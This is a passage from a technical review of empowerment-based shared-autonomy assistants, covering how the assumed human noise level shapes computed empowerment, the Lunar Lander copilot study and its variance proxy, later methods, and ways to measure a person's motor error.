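Measuring empowerment over the whole trajectory gives the person with the cursor a very high value. In a single step, the commands −1 and +1 lead to positions four standard deviations apart, so each step carries 0.91 bits. Over 100 steps, the trajectory therefore carries at least 91 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for the choice of a final position. Nearly all of the difference comes from wiggles along the way. A person who only wants to put the cursor somewhere has no use for these wiggles, and an assistant that rewards them is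 close to counting action sequences again.

Whether feedback increases empowerment can depend on whether the modeller counts the cursor's whole path or only its end position as the outcome. If the outcome is the whole path, an observer can subtract each position from the next to see exactly what each command did, so each step is a separate use of a channel without memory. Capdepuy cites the standard result that feedback can't raise the capacity of such a channel, although it can make messages easier to encode. The end position alone combines the errors of all 100 steps, so the person gains a great deal by correcting them along the way.

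*The Geometry of Empowerment* offers a definition closer to the person with a target. Ji and colleagues replace the action sequence with a skill z, which selects a whole rule for responding to states. Empowerment is the largest possible information between the skill and a later state:

E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | s)

The maximisation covers both the rules and how often the agent picks each skill. For example, "steer to position 40 and stay there" and "steer to position 41 and stay there" are two different skills. Errors the person corrects along the way don't reduce the score, as long as the two skills still lead to distinguishable results.

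The state S₊ is sampled at a random stopping time. The process has a fixed chance of ending after each step, so earlier states count more than later ones. If it ran for about 100 steps on average, 55 per cent of the readings would come before the cursor could travel 80 units. The result is therefore not directly comparable to the 6.6 bits for a fixed horizon. A designer who cares about where the arm is when the person has finished could keep the skills and use a fixed end time instead.

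### Reaction delay

Both closed-loop definitions assume the person can respond to the current state immediately. Real people need time to see an error and react, and a slow connection to a remote robot adds further delay.

Suppose the person moving the cursor sees its position d steps late but remembers the commands they have given since. By the end, they have corrected all the errors except those from the last d + 1 steps. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.5√(d + 1), and the delay reduces empowerment by about ½ log₂(d + 1) bits.

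| Delay | Final error | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 units | 6.6 bits |
| 3 steps | 1 unit | 5.6 bits |
| 15 steps | 2 units | 4.6 bits |
| No correction at all | 5 units | 3.3 bits |

At ten commands a second, the 15-step delay is 1.5 seconds. The menu of 32 positions, at 5 bits, now gives more empowerment than free steering. In Capdepuy's terms, the delay restricts the set of rules the calculation maximises over, because each action can depend only on states the person has had time to see.

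A delay also prevents a modeling error from returning as the time steps get finer. If the programmer fixes the noise per unit of time and divides the same period into more commands, the last command covers less time and has less effect on the final position, so a person who corrects instantly would appear more and more precise. With a delay specified in seconds, the uncorrected noise always covers about the same stretch of time, so the score settles at a finite value.

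In unstable states, errors grow while the person is still reacting. Once an upright pendulum 1 metre long has started to fall, its tilt grows by a factor of about 1.9 in 0.2 seconds. For a 10-centimetre pendulum, the factor is about 7, which is one reason a broomstick is easier to balance on a fingertip than a pencil. An open-loop model with only outcome noise would assign the shorter pendulum higher empowerment, because the same change in angular speed tips it further.

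If the person can correct errors, the assistant also has a reason to keep commands weak when space is limited. Suppose the cursor moves between two walls 200 units apart and the assistant makes every command ten times as strong. The person can already reach every position, so the range doesn't grow, but the error in the last command rises from 0.5 to 5 units. For a person who reacts without delay, estimated empowerment falls from 6.6 bits to 3.3. An assistant that models only outcome noise would compute the same estimate for both settings.

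## What have empowerment-based shared-autonomy experiments shown?

Du and colleagues ran what they believe was the first successful user study of an assistant designed to raise a person's empowerment. Twenty people played a spacecraft-landing game with a copilot, and they landed about twice as often when the copilot's reward included a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The result is good evidence that such a bonus can help, but it can't show how much the assumed noise matters, because the bonus contained no model of the person's errors.

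### Counting end states in a gridworld

Before the user study, the researchers tested the idea in a gridworld. A simulated person heads for a goal, but heavy blocks that only the assistant can move stand in the way. The assistant observes the person and the blocks but doesn't know the goal. It scores a situation as the agent in the lava world does, by sampling trajectories and counting end states. Here it samples 1,000 trajectories, and the end states include the positions of both the person and the blocks. Its human model is deterministic, since it assumes the person can step into any free neighbouring cell.

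The alternative was goal inference, in which the assistant kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every step the person took. The candidates were either all the cells or only two, and in some trials the true goal was missing from the set. The person started either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each side. Each combination had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

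| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.9 |
| Goal inference, two candidates | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.5 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Count of end states | 100% | 5.2 | 100% | 4.8 |
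| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.8 | 100% | 6.7 |

The variance proxy in the last row takes less computation, and the researchers later used it in the landing game. The step averages leave out failed trials, so the 2.3 steps for goal inference over every cell cover only the half of the trials that succeeded. Among the assistants that always succeeded from the centre, counting end states took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with two candidates. Help from an assistant that didn't know the goal therefore slowed the person down, but it was more reliable when the list of goals was long or wrong.

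Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there. A real person would probably have tried something else, so part of the failure rate comes from simulating a person who only waits. An assistant that counts the end states the person can reach has a reason to move the block, because it makes a cell unreachable.

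A noisy human model would probably have led to the same rescue. A person enclosed by blocks can reach only one cell, so their empowerment is zero bits at any slip rate. Opening a way out raises their empowerment above zero as long as their commands have any influence. Noise could affect which block the assistant moves next, but with success rates near 100 per cent, any difference in performance would be hard to detect.

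### A copilot for a lunar lander

In the game Lunar Lander, the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to set a craft down at a random site between two flags. The player has six commands, because the main thruster can be on or off while the side thrusters push left, push right or stay off. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues attribute the game's difficulty on their project page to human reaction time, sensitive controls and the lander's speed.

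The copilot learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each command in each state. The copilot passes on the player's command unless that command's estimate falls below the best one by more than a fixed margin, a scheme that Reddy, Dragan and Levine introduced in 2018. The copilot earns reward for landing at the site but can't observe where the site is. It remembers the player's last 20 commands, though, and one reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues pointed out that it could use them to infer the site, so the experiment is not a pure test of help without goal inference.

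The program uses a proxy for empowerment because estimating empowerment itself in every state would have been too slow for a copilot that learns while a person plays. It simulates 10 trajectories of random commands from the lander's current state and computes the variance of the 10 final positions. This variance replaces E_human in the reward and is weighted by c.

The researchers first used four simulated pilots. Each was an impaired version of a pilot that knew the landing site and landed 58.2 per cent of the time on its own.

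| Simulated pilot | Handicap | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Laggy | repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Sensor | moves left or right towards the site, never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Noop | does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

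The Noisy pilot gained most. The copilot without the bonus made this pilot slightly worse than alone, while the copilot with the bonus nearly tripled its landings. Each figure is the average for the copilot that worked best with that pilot, over 10 random seeds of 100 attempts each. The researchers also chose the bonus's weight based on performance, which gave the copilots with the bonus an advantage. These choices could explain a difference of a few points, but hardly the Noisy pilot's 22-point difference.

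The Noop pilot never gives a command, so it can't benefit from a more controllable lander. Its landing rate still rose from 5.9 to 9.7 per cent with the bonus. If this small difference is real, the bonus also made the copilot better at landing on its own, which may explain some of the improvement for the other pilots.

The amount of information in a pilot's commands doesn't predict whether the bonus helps. If the Noisy pilot's errors are spread evenly over the five wrong commands, it conveys 1.01 bits per step, as calculated earlier. A fresh command from the Laggy pilot gets through only 15 per cent of the time, so this pilot conveys at most 0.15 × log₂ 6 ≈ 0.39 bits per step. The bonus did nothing for the Laggy pilot even though it conveys less information, probably because the copilot without the bonus had already more than tripled that pilot's landings.

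### Twenty people at the controls

The participants in the user study were between 21 and 49 years old. Each practised for 25 games and then played 50 games with each of two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one without. The researchers balanced the order of the copilots across participants and didn't tell them how the copilots differed. Both copilots had trained for 500 games with the Laggy pilot and continued to learn as the participant played.

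Participants landed successfully in 17 per cent of games without the bonus (standard deviation 9 percentage points) and 33 per cent with it (standard deviation 7 percentage points). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (paired t-test, p < 0.0001). The bonus helped people even though it had made no difference to the simulated pilot used in pretraining.

The study didn't test players without a copilot, so its results don't show whether either copilot was better than none. One reviewer also doubted that the copilots learned anything from only 50 games with a person after 500 with a simulated one. Comparing them with copilots that stopped learning after pretraining would have shown whether they did.

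In the survey, participants rated seven statements about each copilot on a scale from 1 to 7. After a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, only one difference remained significant. Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus "made parts of the task easier" (average 6.4 vs. 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). They also rated it higher for having sufficient control over the lander (4.7 vs. 3.6), but the correction raised that p-value from 0.025 to 0.175.

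The study therefore supports a claim about landings more firmly than a claim about feeling in control. With 20 participants and a strict correction, it could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also rated two direct statements, that they preferred the copilot with the bonus and that they were more successful with it. The average answer was 4.9, about two standard errors above the neutral value of 4, and the most frequent answer was 7. In their comments, participants said the copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the lander but left them less control over the side thrusters, which most of them found manageable.

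### What the researchers varied

Du and colleagues varied the noise in the pilot's behaviour by using pilots with different handicaps. They also varied the weight c from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. They didn't vary the noise assumed in the empowerment term, because the variance proxy has no setting for it. For a given lander state, the average bonus was the same whether the Noisy pilot, the Laggy pilot or a person was flying.

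A higher weight on the empowerment bonus made the copilot focus more on stabilising the lander. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A reviewer had suspected that the bonus would discourage landing, since more of the random trajectories end at the same place when the lander is close to its goal. The same effect probably explains why the copilot slowed the lander down, because a fast descent soon brings it to the ground, where the trajectories stop spreading. Speed itself does not change the variance of the 10 end positions, since a constant speed shifts them all by the same amount.

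The bonus also doesn't fall when the copilot takes over. The commands in the random trajectories go straight to the lander, so the variance measures how far commands can move it, no matter who gives them. If the copilot ignored the player, the player's empowerment would be zero, but the bonus would be as large as before. Only the fixed margin in the Q-learning scheme protected the player's commands, and a large bonus can outweigh it.

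When noise dominates, varying the weight c has about the same effect as varying the assumed noise. Empowerment is then roughly proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, v/s², so a bonus of c · v behaves like true empowerment, and raising c tenfold is equivalent to assuming a tenfold smaller noise variance. When the noise is small, reducing it further hardly changes the gaps between states, while raising c widens them. Du and colleagues assume a high signal-to-noise ratio, so their sweep over c can't substitute for a sweep over noise.

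### Why the variance proxy needs equal noise

The spread of end positions has two causes. Different command sequences lead to different average outcomes, and the same sequence can lead to different outcomes because of noise. If the first cause contributes a variance of v and the second s², then

Var(S) = v + s²

The variance proxy is the sum of the variance the commands cause (v) and the variance the noise adds (s²), whereas empowerment depends on their ratio, v/s². In an invented example, the commands cause a variance of 4 in a calm state and the noise adds 0.1. In a turbulent state, the commands cause a variance of 1 and the noise adds 9. By the one-dimensional formula, empowerment is 2.7 bits in the calm state and less than 0.1 bits in the turbulent one. The proxy is 4.1 in the calm state and 10 in the turbulent one, so the copilot would steer toward the turbulent state.

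One of the reviewers raised this problem using the example of a wheelchair user crossing a road. At a pedestrian crossing, the user almost certainly reaches the other side. Jaywalking has many possible outcomes, most of which the user doesn't control, but the proxy would count them all in favour of jaywalking. Du and colleagues list noise that varies between states among the proxy's limitations in the final version of their paper. The conference's acceptance decision also described the assumptions of equal noise and a high signal-to-noise ratio, and the simple test environments, as clear limitations.

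If the noise is the same everywhere, s² is constant, and in one dimension the proxy ranks states in the same order as empowerment. The signal-to-noise ratio still matters because the program estimates the variance from only 10 trajectories. If the end positions are normally distributed, that estimate has a standard error of about 47 per cent of the true variance. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the commands add a variance of 0.1 in one state and 0.2 in another. The second state has nearly twice the empowerment of the first, but the total variances are 1.1 and 1.2, and 10 trajectories can't reliably distinguish them. The copilot would need many visits to similar states to average out the error.

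With more than one direction of movement, total variance and empowerment can rank states differently even when the noise is equal in every direction and very small. Suppose commands can cause variances of 1 and 0.01 in two directions in one state, and 0.4 in both directions in another. The first state has the larger total variance, 1.01 compared with 0.8, but with a noise variance of 0.001 the Gaussian formula gives it about 6.7 bits of empowerment and the second state 8.6. This is because empowerment at low noise depends mainly on the area the outcomes cover, which is small when their spread is long and narrow.

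The printed algorithm may contain another source of error. It flattens the list of final states into a single list of numbers before it computes the variance. If a program does this literally with horizontal positions x and vertical positions y, the result is

½ Var(x) + ½ Var(y) + ¼ (x̄ − ȳ)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the average positions. The last term has nothing to do with control. If every trajectory ended at x = 0 and y = 1, the commands would have no effect at all, but the bonus would be 0.25. A spread with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction would add only 0.01. Above the centre of the screen, this term would reward height itself and could contribute to hovering. A program that computes the variance of each coordinate separately avoids the problem.

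Du and colleagues checked the proxy in two settings. For a pendulum, the proxy's map resembles the known empowerment map, with a maximum at the upright position and low values where the pendulum has too little energy to reach the top. In the gridworld, the proxy worked nearly as often as the count of end states, but reaching the goal took more steps, and in rare cases the proxy led the assistant to block the goal. Neither check covers settings where noise differs between states.

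### Slips that don't change the bonus

Simulating the person's slips in the random trajectories would not repair the proxy. The algorithm contains the instruction "sample action" without naming a distribution, but the obvious choice is to draw each of the six commands with probability 1/6. Suppose each command now comes out wrong with probability e, and the five wrong commands are equally likely. The probability that the lander executes a particular command is

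(1 − e) · 1/6 + 5 · (1/6) · (e/5) = 1/6

which is the same as without slips. If slips at different steps are independent, the executed sequences have the same distribution at every slip rate, and so do the end positions. The expected bonus can't change, whatever the physics of the lander. At e = 5/6, where the person's commands carry no information and true empowerment is zero, the bonus is as large as for a perfect pilot.

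The gridworld score has the same weakness if the assistant samples the person's moves uniformly. Like a variance, a count of distinct end states depends only on where the trajectories end, not on which of them the person intended.

A cursor that moves one unit left or right at each of ten steps illustrates the effect. The table splits the variance of its final position into the part due to intended commands and the part due to slips.

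| Slip probability | Total variance | Part due to intentions | Part due to slips | Most information ten commands can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 bits |
| 10% | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 bits |
| 30% | 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 1.2 bits |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 bits |

If the program drew one direction more often than the other, slips would split the executed commands more evenly between the two and increase the variance. The bonus would then rise as the person became less precise. Errors that add a random amount to a continuous command, such as a tremor, also increase the variance.

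A program can separate the two parts by repeating each intended sequence several times with fresh slips. The spread within one sequence comes from slips, and the spread between the averages of different sequences comes mainly from the person's intentions. With 10 sequences and 10 repeats of each, this takes 100 trajectories per state instead of 10. It also requires an assumed slip rate, which the original proxy doesn't need.

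### Later assistants and their human models

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested a new method in the same gridworld and in harder versions with up to 10 blocks. On the easiest version, the method of Du and colleagues learned faster than the new one and eventually did as well. On the harder versions, it did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The paper also tested both methods in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human play. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91, a random assistant 69 and the older method 5. These experiments compare whole methods, so they don't show whether the lack of a noise model contributed to the older method's low scores.

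The new method doesn't need an explicit human model. It learns to predict future states from the current state and the assistant's action, both with and without the person's current action. The assistant's reward is how much knowing the person's action changes the prediction, which is an estimate of effective empowerment.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the actions the assistant observes. In joystick control, these are the executed commands, including slips. Someone who always intends the same command and never slips has zero effective empowerment. If the same person starts to slip, their observed actions vary and affect the future in different ways, so the score rises. Learning from real behaviour therefore doesn't automatically correct for noise, and the method can count slips as influence.

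The theoretical part of the paper does assume a form of noise. It models the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often, to a degree set by a coefficient β. At β = 0, they would choose at random. For a sufficiently long horizon, the paper derives

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward over many possible goals and e is 2.718. The bound guarantees less reward for a given amount of empowerment as β increases. The learning algorithm doesn't use β, however, and the additional experiments vary other things, such as whether the assistant plans ahead. The researchers didn't test the method with real people.

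*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports a study in which 18 programmers compared two coding assistants. They preferred the one trained for empowerment 78 per cent of the time (p = 0.015) and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often than the other assistant's. They also deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The paper's simulations used a second language model in place of the programmer.

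This method models the human with a language model that estimates how likely a piece of human-written code is. During training, the assistant learns to complete the longest stretch whose probability stays above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses the threshold η. With η = 3, for example, the probability must be more than one in eight. The threshold sets how predictable code must be for the assistant to write it and is not an error rate. A typing error in the training data also makes a stretch improbable, so the method would treat it like a design decision. Even a sweep over η would therefore not measure how the assistant responds to different assumptions about the person's precision.

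*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander to a gridworld with a user and an assistant. When the assistant was highly capable, how often it disempowered the bystander depended heavily on whether it used goal inference or maximised the user's empowerment. One form of disempowerment occurred only when it maximised the user's empowerment. An error in computing the user's empowerment could therefore harm someone other than the user.

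As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the noise level an assistant assumes for the same person and measured how the assistant's behaviour changes. The pendulum sweep described earlier comes closest, but it involved no person and changed the motor along with the map. The difficulty of computing empowerment may be part of the reason. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximises standard empowerment at scale in high-dimensional continuous worlds, and the methods that do scale estimate information from observed behaviour, without a setting for the person's precision. This difficulty doesn't explain the lack of an experiment in a small gridworld, where the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute empowerment with slips directly.

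## How should the noise level be chosen?

Anyone who builds an empowerment-based assistant has to choose an assumed noise level, even without an experiment that compares different levels. Setting it too high does a different kind of harm from setting it too low.

In an invented example, a person steers a gripper along a rail 1 metre long. As in the cursor example, the assistant can replace the steering with a menu of 32 preset positions, which gives 5 bits of empowerment. By the range-over-noise estimate, steering gives more than the menu if the error in the gripper's final position has a standard deviation below about 7.6 millimetres.

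If the person has a strong tremor and the real error is 30 millimetres, steering provides 3.0 bits. An assistant that assumes 3 millimetres computes 6.3 bits and keeps steering, so the person doesn't get the 2 extra bits the menu would provide. If the real error is 3 millimetres but the assistant assumes 15, it computes 4.0 bits for steering and switches to the menu, and a skilled person loses 1.3 bits.

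The first mistake is larger here when measured in bits. But the person with the tremor can keep trying until the gripper lands in the right place, whereas the menu removes every position between the presets, which are about 3 centimetres apart. The second mistake also tends to last, because once the menu has replaced the joystick, the assistant no longer sees any steering that could show how precise the person is.

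This problem especially affects new users. Salge and colleagues point out that uncertainty in the model lowers computed empowerment just as real randomness does, and they leave open how to tell the two apart. An assistant that has rarely observed a person steering could therefore underestimate that person's empowerment, take over fine control, and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

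### Measuring the person's error

The most direct method is to ask the person to hit targets and record where they end up. Psychologists have a standard framework for this, Fitts's law, which dates from 1954. As *Evaluation of the Leap Motion Controller as a New Contact-Free Pointing Device* explains, it treats the distance a person has to move as the signal and the scatter of their movements as the noise. A common version is

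t = a + b log₂(d/w + 1)

where t is the time a movement takes, d the distance to the target and w the target's width. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits, and a and b come from fitting the formula to the data.

To measure precision, researchers replace the width of the target on the screen with an effective width, 4.133 times the standard deviation of the points the person selected. The constant is √(2πe), the same factor as in the range-over-noise estimate. The effective width is therefore the space that one option takes up in that estimate. Dividing the length of the rail by this width gives the effective number of options.

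Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested 48 people without disabilities on an ordinary mouse and on Brainfingers, a headband that moves the pointer using signals from the forehead muscles and eyes, with a small contribution from brain activity. In two-dimensional tasks, people conveyed 5.17 bits per second with the mouse and 0.43 with the headband. At these rates, choosing one of eight equally likely targets takes about 0.6 seconds with the mouse and 7 seconds with the headband.

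Since the same people used both devices, the noise level depends on the device as well as the person. *Trajectory formation principles are the same after mild or moderate stroke* also notes that the constants in Fitts's law depend on both the person and the device. A designer therefore can't measure someone's precision with a mouse and use the result to set the noise level for a joystick.

To convert a rate in bits per second into a noise level, the designer also has to decide how much time the person has. If the two measured rates applied to a movement of 20 centimetres in one second, the standard deviation of the error would be 1.4 millimetres with the mouse and 14 centimetres with the headband. With seven seconds for the same movement, the standard deviation with the headband would drop to about 7 millimetres. Published rates also depend on the formula used for difficulty. The stroke paper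 uses log₂(2d/w), which gives 3.8 bits for a target seven widths away, while the version above gives 3 bits.

People watch the pointer during such a test, so the measured error is what remains after they correct their movements. That error suits a closed-loop model of the end position. Adding it to every command in an open-loop model would count errors that people normally remove.

The error also tends to grow with the size of the command, so a level measured on short movements is too low for long ones. The experiment by Pino and colleagues isn't suited to measuring this growth, because the targets became smaller each time the distance increased. The headband results also come from beginners who had never used such a device before the study and whose main training session lasted about an hour. A designer who relied on the 0.43 figure would underrate anyone who has practised for months.

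Tracking tests come closer to continuous steering. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) had 11 people follow a moving target with a joystick. Part of a person's accuracy comes from predicting the target, so the researchers separately calculated the rate at which people took in information from its latest, unpredicted movements. This rate ranged from 1 to 12 bits per second and rose as the target became harder to predict, which suggests that people put in about as much effort as the task rewarded. An easy tracking test can therefore overestimate a capable person's noise.

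The same experiment measured reaction delay, which a closed-loop model needs. The delay was between 230 and 270 milliseconds for ten participants and about 380 milliseconds for the eleventh, which is between two and four commands at ten commands a second. In the earlier cursor example, a delay of three commands reduced the estimate from 6.6 to 5.6 bits, still more than the menu of 32 positions provides.

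The test is even simpler for button presses. A screen prompts the person for one of the arm's six commands at a time, and the program counts the wrong presses. A test of 600 prompts, one per second, takes ten minutes. If 5 per cent of the presses are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 7 per cent. Ten-step empowerment is then at most 23.2 bits at the lower rate and 20.6 bits at the higher one, so the test can leave the effective number of options uncertain by a factor of about six.

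### Learning from observed behaviour

Calibration takes time, and its results go out of date as a person improves or tires. An assistant could instead estimate how much information the person's behaviour carries about later states from data collected during ordinary use. These data already include the person's slips and tremors, so the estimate doesn't need an assumed noise level.

The result is effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues call the standard measure potential empowerment, and they illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks high potential empowerment climbs to the top, from which it could go down in any direction. An agent that maximises effective empowerment goes down, because where it ends up then reflects the route it chose.

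This difference matters for assistance when a control is rarely used. One of Ji and colleagues' examples is equivalent to a button that works half the time when pressed and never goes off by itself. Its capacity is 0.32 bits, reached by pressing it 40 per cent of the time. If it's an emergency button that the person presses on 1 per cent of occasions, effective empowerment is only 0.035 bits. An assistant that learned from this behaviour would therefore have little reason to keep the button within reach.

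For a given channel, effective empowerment cannot exceed potential empowerment, so it would be a safe underestimate if the assistant observed what the person intended. But the assistant usually observes the executed commands, so slips count as influence, as they do in the methods of the previous section. The estimate can therefore be too low when the person has no reason to use an option, or too high when they use one by accident.

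Prompting solves both problems because the experimenter knows the intended command and decides how often to ask for each one, but it turns the method back into calibration. Observed behaviour is more useful for detecting when a calibration is outdated. For example, if someone starts reversing more of their own commands within a fraction of a second, their slip rate has probably risen, and the assistant could suggest a new test.

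### Grouping outcomes into bins

If end states are sorted into bins, the bin width acts as the noise level and still has to be chosen. A bin of width w limits the number of options about as much as a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of w/4.13. On the 1-metre rail, bins 8.3 centimetres wide and an error of 2 centimetres both give about 12 options. A designer could therefore set the bin width to the effective width from a pointing test.

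Empowerment still depends on how close the agent is to a bin edge. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent can move 0.2 units left or right, and its position is rounded to a whole number. Its empowerment is 0 bits at 1.0 and 1 bit at 1.5, whereas a Gaussian error matched to this bin width gives about 0.37 bits at every position.

The two end points are 0.4 units apart and bin edges are one unit apart, so an edge separates the end points for 40 per cent of starting points. The binned score therefore averages 0.4 bits over the line, close to the Gaussian value. But an assistant looks for the highest score, so it would move the person to a bin edge, where they have no more control than anywhere else. Shifting the bins by several random amounts and averaging the scores would remove this incentive.

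A program can use bins of unequal width, adjusting the edges so that each bin contains about the same number of samples. This prevents most of the data from landing in a few bins. Salge and colleagues warn that the program must then use the same bins for every state, or the scores won't be comparable. They also note that bins with very few samples can create the appearance of information where there is none.

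### Keeping a few distinct sequences

A person probably doesn't think of ten million ways to push a puck, so a model might consider only a handful of clearly different ones. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a method in 2011, called impoverished empowerment. According to Salge and colleagues, it starts with all action sequences of a short length and keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment. It then repeats this from the end point of each one to build longer sequences.

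This greatly reduces computation. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three steps and 15,625 of six. If the program keeps eight of the 125 and extends each by another three steps, it examines only 1,000 six-step sequences. Salge and colleagues call the selected sequences "meta-actions" because the program treats each one as a single move.

A small amount of noise improves the selection of action sequences because it favours sequences whose outcomes overlap less. Without noise, the selection ignores the distance between outcomes. The noise level also determines how far apart the outcomes end up, since separating them by a few standard deviations of the noise raises the computed empowerment substantially, but separating them further adds very little.

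The method also requires the designer to choose how many sequences to keep. With eight, the first round can't give more than 3 bits, and every state with eight well-separated outcomes scores about the same. The method might discard a sequence that looks redundant after three steps but would have led somewhere useful later. It is a good way to look further ahead with limited computing power, but the designer still has to get the noise level that guides the selection from another source, ideally a measurement.

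### Checking whether the choice matters

A measurement leaves a range of plausible noise levels, and often any value in that range would lead the assistant to do the same thing. A designer can check this as follows:

1. List the actions available to the assistant, including leaving the controls alone.
2. Choose a range of noise levels from the measurements, wide enough to cover a tired day and longer movements than those in the test.
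3. Compute empowerment after each action at several levels across the range, and add the other parts of the assistant's reward.
4. Find the levels at which the preferred action changes.
5. Let the assistant act on the score only if the same action wins across the whole range, by more than the error of the computation.

For the gripper on the rail, the scores are:

| Assumed error | Steering | Menu of 32 positions | Higher score |
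|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 6.9 bits | 5 bits | steering |
| 5 mm | 5.6 bits | 5 bits | steering |
| 7.6 mm | 5.0 bits | 5 bits | equal |
| 10 mm | 4.6 bits | 5 bits | menu |
| 20 mm | 3.6 bits | 5 bits | menu |
| 40 mm | 2.6 bits | 5 bits | menu |

If a person's measured error is between 2 and 5 millimetres, the assistant should leave the steering alone, whatever the exact value in that range. If the error is between 10 and 20 millimetres, the menu scores higher throughout. Between 5 and 10 millimetres, the preferred action depends on the exact error, which isn't known precisely enough. The assistant could then offer the menu as an extra and let the person decide, or the designer could measure again. Replacing the steering would be hard to justify, because it would remove the person's fine control and prevent the assistant from learning more about it.

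Testing only the two ends of the noise range can miss a change in which state scores higher, because two states' scores can cross twice. For example, one state might offer one strong direction of movement and two very weak ones, while another offers two directions that are each almost as strong as the first state's strongest. The first state scores higher when noise is very high, because only the strongest direction counts, and also when noise is extremely low, because it has three directions instead of two. The second state scores higher at noise levels in between.

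The check should also cover the form of the noise model. In the earlier 100-step cursor example, the same error per command gave 3.3 bits of empowerment for a person who couldn't correct it and 6.6 for one who could, a difference as large as that produced by a tenfold change in the noise level. Whether the noise acts on the command or on the outcome can matter just as much. Repeating the calculation for each combination takes time, but the fast linear method makes it feasible for a set of typical situations before anyone uses the assistant.

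### What a correct noise level can't fix

Even if the noise level is exactly right, computed empowerment can be high when the available choices have almost no value to the person. The result from Ji and colleagues mentioned earlier, about many outcomes in a small space, shows how much empowerment and value can differ.

The construction in their appendix has a start state and K target states, all within a distance ε of one central point. The agent has K skills, and each one takes it directly to its own target, where it stays for good. An observer reads the state at a random time. With probability 1 − γ, the agent hasn't left the start state yet and the reading reveals nothing. With probability γ, the reading shows a target and therefore identifies the skill. If the agent uses all the skills equally often, the information is

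I = γ log₂ K

In a continuous space, any number of targets fits into the ball, so this has no upper limit.

If the reward changes by at most one point per unit of distance, the most that choosing a skill can gain falls from the earlier limit of 2ε to 2γε, because the reading shows a target only with probability γ.

Real actuator noise would blur targets packed this closely, so the information would be finite, but the mismatch remains at ordinary noise levels. A person who can position a tool anywhere within 1 millimetre, with an error of 0.01 millimetres, has 4.6 bits of empowerment. Even an assistant with a perfectly accurate noise model therefore prefers this to the earlier 2-bit choice among the four corners of a table. Yet at one point per metre, choosing well within the millimetre gains at most a thousandth of a point. The sensitivity check wouldn't catch this, because the two options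 rank the same at every noise level below about 0.06 millimetres.

A mismatch can also occur when there are only a few possible outcomes. Ji and colleagues compare a state with two perfectly reliable outcomes, which has 1 bit of empowerment, with a state that has three outcomes, each of which the agent reaches on 23 of 30 attempts when it tries to. The second state has only 0.57 bits, but by their measure the agent benefits more there from choosing after it learns the rewards. This result depends on how they scale the rewards, which vary more with three outcomes than with two. If the rewards are equally variable, the first state gives slightly more benefit. The second gives more again if the agent reaches the intended outcome there 80 per cent of the time. It then has 0.66 bits and an average reward of 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 1 bit and 0.56 for the first.

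A designer could fix the tool example by adding outcome noise on purpose. With a tolerance of 1 centimetre, choosing among positions within a millimetre adds almost nothing to computed empowerment, while choosing among the four corners of the table still adds 2 bits. But the same tolerance would also leave out the fine control a person needs to thread a needle. Setting a tolerance means judging which differences matter to the person, and maximising empowerment was supposed to let an assistant help without making that judgement.
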